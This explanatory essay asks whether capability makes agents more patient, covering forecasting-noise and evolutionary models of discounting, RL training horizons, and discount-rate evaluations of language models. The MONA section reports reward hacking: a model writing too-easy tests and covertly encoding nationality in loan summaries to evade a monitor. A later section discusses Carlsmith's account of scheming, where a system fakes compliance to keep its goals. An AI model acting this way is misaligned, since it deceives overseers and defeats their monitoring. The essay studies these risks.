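If schooling is the main cause, the content of an AI system's training matters most. Capability could still play a part, as it may have for the children in Istanbul who remembered the lesson longest. A more capable system might learn more thoroughly whatever its training teaches about waiting. It would then become more patient if developers rewarded it for distant results, and less patient if they rewarded it for quick ones.

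## Could better forecasting alone make an agent act more patiently?

If planning capacity makes people patient, one reason may be that it helps them forecast. The value of a more distant reward is harder to judge, and a careful agent gives less weight to what it cannot judge well. An agent that learns to forecast better would then wait more often, even if it cares no more about the future than before. This is the strongest argument for extending the human correlation to AI, because it depends only on the agent having to estimate the future, not on human biology, family or schooling.

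Gabaix and Laibson (2022) model this idea mathematically in *Myopia and Discounting*. In one example, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. Steering around it now would reduce the driver's well-being by 2 units, and hitting it will reduce it by 4. But because most potholes are small and this one is hard to see, such drivers estimate the loss from hitting it at only 1.3 units on average, so they don't steer around it. To a passenger who knew how deep the hole was, the driver would seem not to care about the next ten seconds.

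### How poor foresight produces a discount rate

Consider an agent with no time preference at all. A reward that arrives after t days is worth u to it. The agent does not know u, but by imagining the reward it forms an impression x, which is u plus an error. The derivation needs two assumptions:

- Before it imagines this particular reward, the agent expects rewards of this kind to be worth 0 on average, with a variance of s².
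- The error is 0 on average and has a variance of σ²t, so impressions become less reliable in proportion to the delay.

The agent should not take x at face value, because an unusually strong impression probably owes something to error. Suppose it multiplies x by some weight w. The expected squared error of its estimate is then

(1 − w)² × s² + w² × σ²t

The first term is the cost of trusting the impression too little, and the second is the cost of trusting it too much. Their sum is smallest when

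w = s² / (s² + σ²t) = 1 / (1 + (σ²/s²)t)

Errors cancel out on average, so the agent's average estimate of a reward worth u is

u / (1 + (σ²/s²)t)

This is the hyperbolic formula with k = σ²/s². Gabaix and Laibson call the result as-if discounting. The agent behaves as though later rewards mattered less, but it does so because its forecasts of them are uncertain. They prove that a researcher who fitted a standard model to the agent's choices would find a discount function, even though the agent doesn't discount.

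Halving the noise variance halves k. Suppose a reward is worth 20, and s² is 100:

| Noise variance per day (σ²) | k | Average estimate at 50 days | Average estimate at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 18.2 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If the noise variance halves, the agent values a reward 100 days away as highly as it used to value one 50 days away. The agent could halve the variance by imagining the reward twice, independently, and averaging the two estimates. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance, and therefore k, by n. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that more intelligent people may forecast better because they run more of these mental simulations. A machine might do the same by computing for longer.

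The model also shows how coherent aims and poor forecasts could produce choices that look incoherent. Someone might take $50 today over $80 in 60 days, but prefer the $80 if both were a year further off. An agent with no time preference could reverse in this way because its forecast of the nearer reward improves first. Its wishes today and tomorrow do not conflict, so it would not pay to commit itself to a plan. Gabaix and Laibson point out that people seldom pay for such commitments either.

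The prediction that better forecasters wait more depends on the agent expecting future rewards to be worth 0 on average. If it expects a type of reward to be worth 1, and a particular one is worth only 0.5, poor foresight makes that reward look better than it is. With k = 0.1 and a delay of 10 days, the agent's average estimate is 0.75. Halving the noise lowers the estimate to 0.67, so the better forecaster is less willing to wait. Gabaix and Laibson consider 0 a natural starting point because good and bad events are both common, but an optimistic agent would become less patient about mediocre rewards as its forecasts improved.

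### Do abler people wait because they forecast better?

People with higher ability make better forecasts in at least one area. D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *IQ, Expectations, and Choice*, found that high-IQ men made 50 percent smaller errors than other men when forecasting inflation. D'Acunto and colleagues also found that, in controlled tasks, people with lower IQs were worse at forecasting quantities that tend to return to an average.

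Other evidence connects understanding with patience. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys facing an abstract choice on a screen behaved as if rewards lost 10 percent of their value per second. When the same choice took the form of a foraging task, the monkeys hardly discounted. They also cite an experiment in which people chose more patiently when they had an hour to think before dividing work between the present and a later date. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that when experts recommend patience, people who fear they are choosing badly follow the advice twice as often as others. People who firmly preferred early money would have little reason to follow it.

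Deck and Jahedi found that a mental load made people more impatient about money, but not about consumer goods or snacks. This fits the forecasting explanation less well, though perhaps people know from experience what a snack will be worth to them and hardly need to forecast it.

Better forecasting also seems unlikely to have much effect on answers to money questionnaires, which state the amount and the date. Respondents only have to forecast how useful the money will be when it comes. That may be hard for someone with an uncertain income, but an AI system answering a hypothetical question about $80 has no future expenses to imagine.

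### Why a planner with a poor model should look less far ahead

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) reached a similar result for artificial planners. They studied a machine that learns a model of its world from limited data, then works out the best way to act in that model. The task has an evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, which determines how much later rewards count towards the machine's score. The machine chooses its actions using a separate planning discount factor, γ. When its model is poor, the machine often scores better if γ is lower than γ_eval.

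The reason is overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Suppose a robot can take a nearby reward worth 12 or follow one of ten distant routes, each worth 10. It estimates the value of each route with an independent error whose standard deviation is 2. There is an 82 percent chance that at least one route will look better than 12, in which case the robot will follow it and get 10 instead of 12. A robot that ignored distant routes would always take the 12. If the standard deviation of the errors fell to 1, the chance of being misled would fall to 21 percent. A robot that ignored distant routes would also miss one that really was worth 15, and this drawback matters more once its estimates are good enough to find such a route.

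A machine with a longer horizon can be misled in more ways. In a world with ten states and two possible actions in each, there are 1,024 policies, or complete rules for what to do in every state. Jiang and colleagues assume that the machine knows the immediate rewards but has to learn where its actions lead. If γ = 0 and no two actions tie, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state can look best. As γ rises, the number of policies that could look best under some model of the world never falls, and it eventually reaches at least 256. Data that are sufficient for choosing among a few policies may not be enough for choosing among hundreds.

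Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the machine can lose compared with perfect planning. With high probability, the loss is no more than

R × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + C(γ)/√n

where R is the largest possible reward per step and n is the number of times the machine has observed each action in each state. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards, which disappears when γ reaches γ_eval. The second is the cost of overfitting. C(γ) grows with γ, but the whole term shrinks as data accumulate, so the γ that minimises the sum moves up towards γ_eval.

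Experiments in 1,000 randomly generated worlds showed the same pattern. The evaluation factor was 0.99, and the machine learned from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data but averaged less than 0.65 even with 50 runs. In another test, the planner had an accurate model of a problem too large to solve completely, so it sampled possible futures before each move. The best planning depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. This test more closely resembles an AI system getting more computing power without learning new facts.

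Gabaix and Laibson's agent accounts for how unreliable its forecasts are, while the planner treats its model as accurate and needs a shorter horizon to compensate, crudely, for the model's errors. Improving the model does not automatically lengthen the horizon, because a person or a program still has to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues show that testing several values of γ on data held back from training can identify one that performs nearly as well as the best. Developers who tune their systems this way would therefore tend to lengthen the planning horizon as their models improved, though never beyond the horizon over which they score the system.

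### Hyperbolic answers with no delay

If people discount hyperbolically because the future is hard to foresee, the pattern should disappear when no delay is involved. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with 500 people. In some questions, participants valued a delayed payment, such as $50 in 12 months. In others, they valued an immediate payment, such as $50 reduced by 4 percent 12 times in a row. The second kind has a correct answer, $30.64 in this example, and participants can only lose money by giving a different one.

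People made hyperbolic-looking errors even without real delays. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. As the number of steps grew, apparent impatience fell 86 percent as much as it did with real delays. People who gave low values in one kind of question also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.34).

A simple error is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose someone valuing $100 that shrinks by 4 percent per step always gives an answer halfway between the correct value and $50:

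| Steps | Correct value | Answer | Loss per step implied by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.00 | $73.00 | 27% |
| 12 | $61.27 | $55.64 | 4.8% |
| 24 | $37.54 | $43.77 | 3.4% |
| 84 | $3.24 | $26.62 | 1.6% |

This person would look very impatient at one step and unusually patient at 84, only because the answers do not vary enough.

Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Enke and colleagues asked 645 people about payments on real dates and how certain they were of each answer. Unsure participants looked less patient than the others over short delays and more patient over long ones. Among answers that were both certain and consistent when repeated, impatience declined only a tenth as much as among the rest. In the other experiment, participants had 25 seconds to answer, and the amounts or dates appeared as sums, so that $40 became "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12". This made the answers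 more hyperbolic. But the errors do not explain everything. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future, people became slightly more patient, and this effect was unrelated to how sure they were.

More able people probably make fewer such errors, so they would look more patient over short delays even if they didn't care more about the future or foresee it better. Burks, Boyle, Dohmen and their colleagues all used delays of a year or less, so these errors may have raised their correlations between ability and patience. Over delays of several years, the same errors should make less able people look more patient. Yeh and colleagues used delays of up to ten years and still found a correlation of the usual size, so the errors probably don't fully explain the correlation.

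Critics question how much the shrinking payments reveal about ordinary choices. They mostly object to Oprea's similar experiments on risk, in which participants valued gambles and riskless sums described in the same complicated way. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, 75 percent of participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued the riskless sums correctly but still showed the usual biases with real gambles. Confused people tend to choose answers near the middle of a list, which can create both the bias and its correlation with cognitive skill. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the average valuations of participants who made no mistakes still show the pattern.

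*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the resemblance between risky and riskless choices mostly faded when participants understood the task. It also found that people often report low confidence for reasons other than confusion, such as doubt that a gamble will turn out well. If the same is true of choices about time, Enke and colleagues overestimate the share of hyperbolic discounting that comes from error. But confusion is still a problem for the correlation between ability and patience, because less able participants are more likely to be confused.

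A hyperbolic curve can also arise without noise or error. In *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020), a person chooses whichever payment makes their wealth grow faster. Suppose they can look for the next payment as soon as they receive this one. Then $100 in 10 days brings in $10 a day and $150 in 20 days brings in $7.50 a day, so they take the $100. If both payments come 30 days later, they bring in $2.50 and $3 a day, so the person takes the $150. Here k depends only on how long the person must wait for the earlier payment. A more capable person in the same circumstances would make the same choices.

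### What better forecasting cannot supply

The evidence that poor forecasting explains the link between ability and patience in humans is therefore mixed, but the mechanism could still operate in machines. If it does, a more capable system will discount distant rewards less than a weaker system with the same objective, as long as the extra capability improves its forecasts of those rewards. The effect would vary by subject. A system that can predict how a program will behave in a year, but not how an election will turn out, should look much further ahead when it writes software than when it plans a campaign.

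The mechanism cannot make a system more patient than its objective. If an agent really discounts by γ per step and also forecasts imperfectly, the average weight it gives to a reward t steps away is γ^t/(1 + kt). For a reward 60 steps away, the weights are:

| k from forecasting noise | No real discounting (γ = 1) | Real discounting (γ = 0.9) | Only the first 30 steps count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.0008 | 0 |
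| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.0011 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0018 | 0 |

Perfect foresight more than doubles the reward's weight in the first two cases, but in the second the weight is still close to zero. In the third case, foresight makes no difference. For example, if a customer-service system cared only about the rating a customer gives at the end of a conversation, it would use even perfect knowledge of the customer's next ten years only to get a better rating today.

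Better forecasting also does not give an agent its goals. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, u is what the agent would value if it could foresee outcomes clearly, and the noise affects only how well it foresees them. Better forecasts would help both a system that wants a forest in two hundred years and one that wants a tidy desk by noon, but they would not make the second system want the forest.

Forecasts may also have a limit to how much they can improve, as Barak and Edelman argue. Suppose a noise variance of 0.5 per day remains however much the agent thinks, in the example where s² is 100. Then k cannot fall below 0.005, and a reward ten years away gets at most about 5 percent of its full weight.

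The shape of an AI system's discount curve is poor evidence about this mechanism. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that hyperbolic curves fit the choices of larger language models better, while *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds no orderly pattern in most models' choices over time. Language models may also have learned to give hyperbolic answers from human writing.

A more informative test would be to give a system accurate forecasts and see whether its choices change. A system that ignored distant consequences because it could not predict them should start to take them into account. If it still ignores them, the more likely explanation is that its objective does not extend that far. This matters for safety because a weak system with a long-term objective could look harmlessly short-sighted, then start to act on that same objective as its forecasts improved.

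## What did evolution shape in people, and what does training shape in AI?

Humans descend from people who lived long enough to have children, so natural selection could influence how they weigh the present against the future. AI developers, by contrast, may score a system on a task that lasts a few hours, adjust it, and start again with an unrelated task. Humans already care about their own future, so ability may affect them differently than it would affect a system without that concern.

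### Why would natural selection favour impatience?

Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, ask how natural selection would lead people to weigh a child now against a child later. A parent who waits may die first, and if the population is growing, a later child makes up a smaller share of it. If each person's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, selection favours a discount rate equal to the mortality rate plus the population growth rate. With 2 percent annual mortality and 1 percent annual growth, about 1.35 births ten years from now would match one birth today.

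This rate seems too low to explain how people behave. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that annual mortality over our evolutionary history ran from 1 percent at age ten to 4 percent at age sixty, while the population hardly grew. But studies of modern people have estimated discount rates as high as 12 to 20 percent a year.

Disasters that strike everyone at once could account for part of the gap. Suppose 2 percent of people die in an ordinary year, but an epidemic kills 90 percent of people of all ages about once a century. Average mortality is then 2.9 percent a year. To avoid dying out, the population must grow by about 2.3 percent in each ordinary year. A parent who delays a birth therefore loses 2.0 percent a year to the risk of death and 2.3 percent to other people's growing families, or 4.3 percent in all.

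Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, gives three reasons for people to prefer consumption now over consumption later. They may expect to be better off later, so an extra meal will matter less. Their remaining capacity to have children declines with age. And the benefits of a long investment may go to their children, who share only half their genes. Rogers predicted a long-term interest rate of about 2 percent a year from this halving in each generation. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept the basic approach but show that the 2 percent figure does not follow from it.

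Rogers also predicts that young adults will be less patient than their elders, a difference unrelated to ability. Surprisingly, differences in mortality hardly affected the predictions. In a population of stable size, high mortality must be matched by high fertility, which makes surviving to a later age more valuable.

People also have less reason to wait when they have something better to do. In *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) describe a lawyer who is paid by the hour on weekdays and can either queue for a tasty lunch or buy a duller one at once. The lawyer might sensibly buy the dull lunch on a Tuesday and queue on a Saturday. Someone who saw only the Tuesday choice might call the lawyer impatient.

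### How an unknown danger produces a hyperbolic curve

A reward may disappear while someone waits for it. A rival may eat stored food, or the person who promised money may go bankrupt. The chance per day that the reward disappears is called the hazard rate, λ. If λ is known and constant, the chance that the reward is still there after t days is e^(−λt), so a careful agent will discount exponentially.

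In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked what the agent should do if it does not know λ. Suppose low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, according to an exponential distribution with mean k:

f(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k)

To find the overall chance that the reward survives, we average e^(−λt) over all possible hazard rates:

∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

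Both integrals run from 0 to infinity. The integral of e^(−aλ) over that range is 1/a, and here a is 1/k + t, so the result is

(1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic formula. Sozou derived it from uncertainty about whether a reward will arrive, and Gabaix and Laibson derived the same curve from errors in judging how much the reward will be worth.

The curve flattens because surviving is evidence of safety. If a reward is still there after a year, the hazard rate was probably low all along. With k = 0.02 per day:

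| Days waited | Chance the reward survives if λ is known to be 0.02 | Chance if λ is unknown with mean 0.02 | Expected hazard rate per day, given survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 365 | 0.0007 | 0.12 | 0.24% |

An agent that learns in this way has no reason to reverse its preferences. For example, the woman with k = 0.02 plans a year ahead to take $80 on day 425 rather than $50 on day 365. If both offers still stand on day 365, she has learned that they are fairly safe, and her k has fallen to 0.0024. The $80 is now worth about $70 to her, so she still waits. She would change her mind only if she kept using k = 0.02 out of habit, as though the offers were new.

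There is some evidence that people discount delayed rewards because they might not receive them. Story and colleagues cite a study in which people's estimates of the chance of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with the delay. People whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply.

Robson and Samuelson object that Sozou's model assumes evolution favours whoever consumes the most in total, regardless of when. In their own model, people would discount later births in a growing population even without any danger. Their model can also produce a discount rate that falls over time, but it falls with a person's age, so it does not cause reversals either.

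### What does ability add to a creature with lasting drives?

These models all explain why people care about the future without appealing to intelligence. Robson and Samuelson point out that evolution gave people lifelong preferences for things such as food, shelter and status, rather than making them calculate their reproductive success. For example, a farmer will be hungry in February whether or not she thinks about it in September.

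Ability can help the farmer act on that future hunger. She may predict the winter more accurately, build a store that keeps out rats, or see that a dull week of threshing now will feed her children later. In Sozou's terms, she can estimate the hazard rate better and lower it. Each of these would make her look more patient without changing her drives.

Ability could also make her less patient if it gives her better uses for an hour, as it does for the lawyer, or for a sack of seed.

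On this account, people's patience depends on both their ability and their lasting drives. Nearly everyone has such drives, so the correlation between ability and patience in humans reflects only differences in ability. We cannot infer from it what ability would do in a system without lasting drives. Whether an AI system has lasting aims depends on how developers train it.

### What sets the horizon of an AI system?

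Most current systems start as language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of human writing. This stage is the most likely to pass on a human link between ability and patience, because people wrote the text. But the text includes both patient and impatient reasoning, and a more capable model can imitate both more accurately, so better imitation does not by itself favour patience.

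Developers then often train the model on human feedback. People rate its answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A rating may come seconds after the answer, but the rater can still consider long-term effects. For example, a financial adviser might give a high rating to a pension plan that pays off in thirty years. So the model can learn to give far-sighted advice, even though nothing that happens after the rating affects its training.

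To build agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, developers add reinforcement learning. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) notes that they typically train the model on examples first. In reinforcement learning, the horizon depends on the discount factor, γ, and on the length of the episode, the stretch of activity that developers score. According to *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), an agent's episode ends when the agent stops or runs out of turns or room for text. A set of tests then checks the result.

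*T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes this kind of training in unusual detail. T1 is an agent from the Chinese company Tencent that works at a computer's command line. Its longest tasks can take 300 turns or more. For example, it might have to search hundreds of past changes to a program for the one that introduced a fault, repair the fault and prove that the repair works. Its reward is the number of automatic tests it passes, divided by 20. This reward comes only at the last token, and the discount factor, γ, is 1.

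With γ at 1, success after 300 turns counts as much as success after three. Training applies γ to every token, so a lower value would greatly shrink the weight of the final reward early in a long task. If T1 writes 10,000 tokens during a task and γ is 0.999, the final reward has about 1/22,000 of its full weight at the start. The developers therefore train T1 to be perfectly patient within the task and give no weight to anything that happens after it.

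As tasks get longer, a single reward at the end gives sparser and noisier guidance about each step, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents. In Yang and colleagues' first attempt, the agent earned a reward only for solving the whole task, and it never did better than a model trained on examples alone. When they rewarded each test passed instead, the share of benchmark tasks solved rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) reward progress at every step. Earlier rewards do not necessarily shorten the horizon, since training can still credit each action with all the rewards that follow it.

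Details of training can also unintentionally make an agent more or less persistent. When Yang and colleagues experimented with a smaller model, the agent took more and more turns in order to pass more tests. In the main run, they started 560 attempts at a time and used the first 512 to finish. This saved computing time, but they acknowledge that it slightly biased training against the longest attempts.

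Memory across sessions lets a system resume a goal from an earlier session, but doesn't give it a reason to. If developers score each session separately, the system learns to use its notes to do well in the current session. Scoring a month of sessions together also gives it an incentive to write notes that will be useful later, because the training episode is then in effect a month long.

Finally, developers write guidelines describing the character they want a system to have, and train the system to fit them. If the guidelines include protecting a user's long-term interests, this training could give the system a concern for what happens to the user well after the conversation ends. That concern would come from what the developers wrote, and a less capable system could have it too, though it might act on it less well.

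### How MONA separates capability from horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that deliberately limits the time horizon. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The researchers are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because people may not recognise what an early step is for.

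In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

With MONA, it learns to maximise only

reward now + approval now

This is the same as setting γ to 0. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The system can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

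In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, even if they were too easy, and another reward when its program passed them. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Value of writing them in ordinary training (γ = 1) | Value of writing them with MONA |
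|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, because they make the second step easier. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. Farquhar and colleagues found that the model with ordinary training learned to write easy tests and earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs were worse and did badly on a separate set of good tests.

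In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely detected this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

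In a third experiment, a simple program on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. With a long enough horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward, but it did not learn to do this with MONA.

In each experiment, both versions got the same reward at each step and differed only in how far back training credited earlier steps for later rewards. This is good evidence that designers can change a system's horizon without making it less competent, at least on small problems. But the language-model experiments had only two steps, and the longer experiment took place in a toy world.

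MONA also depends on keeping the approval separate from real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each loan summary, the model again learned to covertly include nationality in the summaries. And MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers.

MONA's main drawback is that the system will not discover good plans that the overseer cannot appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may not understand. They do not recommend it for today's systems, whose errors people can still mostly detect and correct.

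### Will the market select for persistence anyway?

Developers can limit a system's horizon, but they may have little reason to. A MONA system earns less measured reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, so it will tend to look worse to a company that compares systems by their scores. Customers also want agents that can take over long tasks. Hu and colleagues describe growing interest in agents that work for hours or days on economically valuable tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes another agent, says the agent's reinforcement learning "targets sustained progress" on long tasks.

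Commercial investment is a better argument for persistent AI than the correlation between ability and patience in humans. If companies spend money on making agents both more capable and better at long tasks, the two will rise together, even if neither causes the other. Schooling may similarly raise both ability and patience in people.

The argument applies only where customers want long tasks done. A company that sells instant translation might use a very capable model and reward it one sentence at a time. Even a long project doesn't always need an agent with a long horizon, because a human manager can divide the project into pieces and judge each one separately, as the overseer in MONA does with each step.

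Even where the argument holds, it implies only that agents will keep working until the task is done. An agent that repairs a program over three days does not need to care what happens to the program next year.

### Can a goal outlast the episode?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes goals that stop at the end of the episode from goals that reach past it. If its episode lasts a week, a system with a within-episode goal has no reason to help with a takeover that will take six months, while a system with a beyond-episode goal might.

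Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action over which training directly penalises a system for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to July, an episode cannot be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter.

The period may differ from what developers call an episode. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which, each day, an agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The researchers treated each day as a separate episode, so one would expect the agent to take the point. Agents trained with one common method did, but with another method and certain settings, some agents learned to give the points away almost 90 percent of the time. The only way to be sure how far ahead the incentives extend is to examine the training process closely and test it.

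T1's incentives probably end with the task. It works in an isolated computing environment that is shut down after scoring, so it has little opportunity to affect its rewards in later tasks. Still, it could have learned a goal that extends beyond the task. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a system for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A system whose goal is to collect coins within ten minutes and one whose goal is to collect as many as possible forever may behave identically in training. If they do, training doesn't directly select for one over the other.

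Carlsmith gives several reasons why the longer goal might arise:

- Goals may not come with a time limit unless something adds one. A system that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still want an unsolved problem solved after the five minutes are up.
- A system may measure time in steps or words rather than in hours, so a limit it learned in training may not match any date in the real world.
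- A system may start with a jumble of habits and impulses, then reflect on them and settle on a simpler aim with no end date.
- Developers may want a long-term goal. A company could reward a system today for decisions that seem likely to increase its profits over many years.

The last of these fits commercial selection best, because the developers are then looking for a long-term goal rather than producing one by accident. It also shows a limit of MONA, which likewise uses approval to reward far-sighted actions as they happen. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control what happens after the current step, but they accept that a system might still plan to do so for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it.

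There are also reasons to expect goals to stay within the episode. Training penalises a longer-term goal whenever the system gives up reward to pursue it. If the maths system spent its five minutes writing to the world's mathematicians, asking them to solve the problem one day, it would score nothing. Training also works through many tiny adjustments, and Carlsmith doubts that one tiny adjustment could turn someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. But he does not rule out that many such adjustments together could.

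Some people try to improve the world a trillion years from now, often after much reflection on ethics. Natural selection cannot have rewarded anyone for consequences that distant, because life has been evolving for only a few billion years. Carlsmith treats this as evidence that such goals are possible, but not that they are likely, because many reflective people choose short-term goals. The people who chose long-term goals also started with drives that last a lifetime and affection for their children, so their goals had to lengthen less than those of an AI whose tasks all end within days.

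Longer tasks could make the question less important. If developers train agents on six-month projects, training will directly favour plans that reach six months ahead, and a goal limited to one training episode will be much less reassuring.

Developers can also look for goals that extend beyond the episode and train against them. For example, they could offer the coin-collecting system one coin now or a hundred after the episode ends, and penalise it for choosing the hundred. Carlsmith expects this to work best before a system understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a system that wants to keep collecting coins indefinitely may take the single coin so that its developers leave its goal unchanged.

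## Do more capable AI models make more patient choices?

In 2023, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh found that early language models were less patient than people when choosing between sums of money paid on different dates. Jillian Ross and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2024.

Models have become far more capable since then, and most of the newer ones seem more patient. But one of the most capable models in the main comparison is also among the least patient, and some models look patient or impatient depending on how researchers ask the question.

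### Implied interest rates of 16 models

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For a delay of one year, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repeats, and then worked out which annual interest rate best matched each model's choices. A lower rate means more patience. For example, a model that takes $100 now over $104 in a year, but waits for $106, has an implied rate of about 5 percent.

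They also gave each model a reliability score, which would be 1 if a single interest rate fitted all its choices perfectly.

| Developer | Model | Implied annual rate | Rate at one month | Rate at five years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| | Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
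| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| | Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
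| | GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| | o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| | GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

The three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) have an average implied rate of 8.5 percent, while the 13 from 2025 average 5.9 percent. This is some evidence that more capable models are more patient. But GPT-5 is less patient than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less patient than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Google model in the test, is almost as impatient as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

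Eight of the models also took three tests of business skill: buying equipment on a budget, assigning workers to tasks and setting prices. Across these eight, the correlation between patience and the average score at the hardest level is −0.33, so the more capable models tended to be slightly less patient. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation is 0.11. Eight models are too few to show whether more capable models are more patient. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.33 runs from −0.84 to 0.49, which includes the human correlation of 0.23.

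The trend in reliability is clearer. Newer models score higher, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.52). The more able truck drivers in Burks and colleagues' study also chose more consistently. But reliability doesn't imply patience, because a model that always applied a 40 percent discount rate would be perfectly reliable and very impatient.

### Does a low rate mean that the model is patient?

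In this question, the model chooses for a user, so its answer is financial advice. Good advice about money often doesn't depend on anyone's patience. Suppose a woman can save or borrow at 5 percent a year and is offered either $100 now or $110 in a year. Even if she wants to spend the money today, she should choose the $110, because she can borrow $100 now, repay $105 in a year and keep $5. A good adviser would therefore compare the offer with the market interest rate.

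Short-term US government debt paid roughly 4 to 5 percent for much of 2024 and 2025, and nine of the 16 models have implied rates between 3.8 and 5.9 percent. The newer models may simply be better at giving standard financial advice. If so, their implied rates will not keep falling towards zero as models become more capable, and may rise when market rates do.

Gemini 3 Pro's explanations also concern the user. In one of 20 repeats, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the money in an emergency, the payer might default, and an extra $5 might not be worth "the mental load of a future receivable". A cautious adviser could give the same reasons without being personally impatient.

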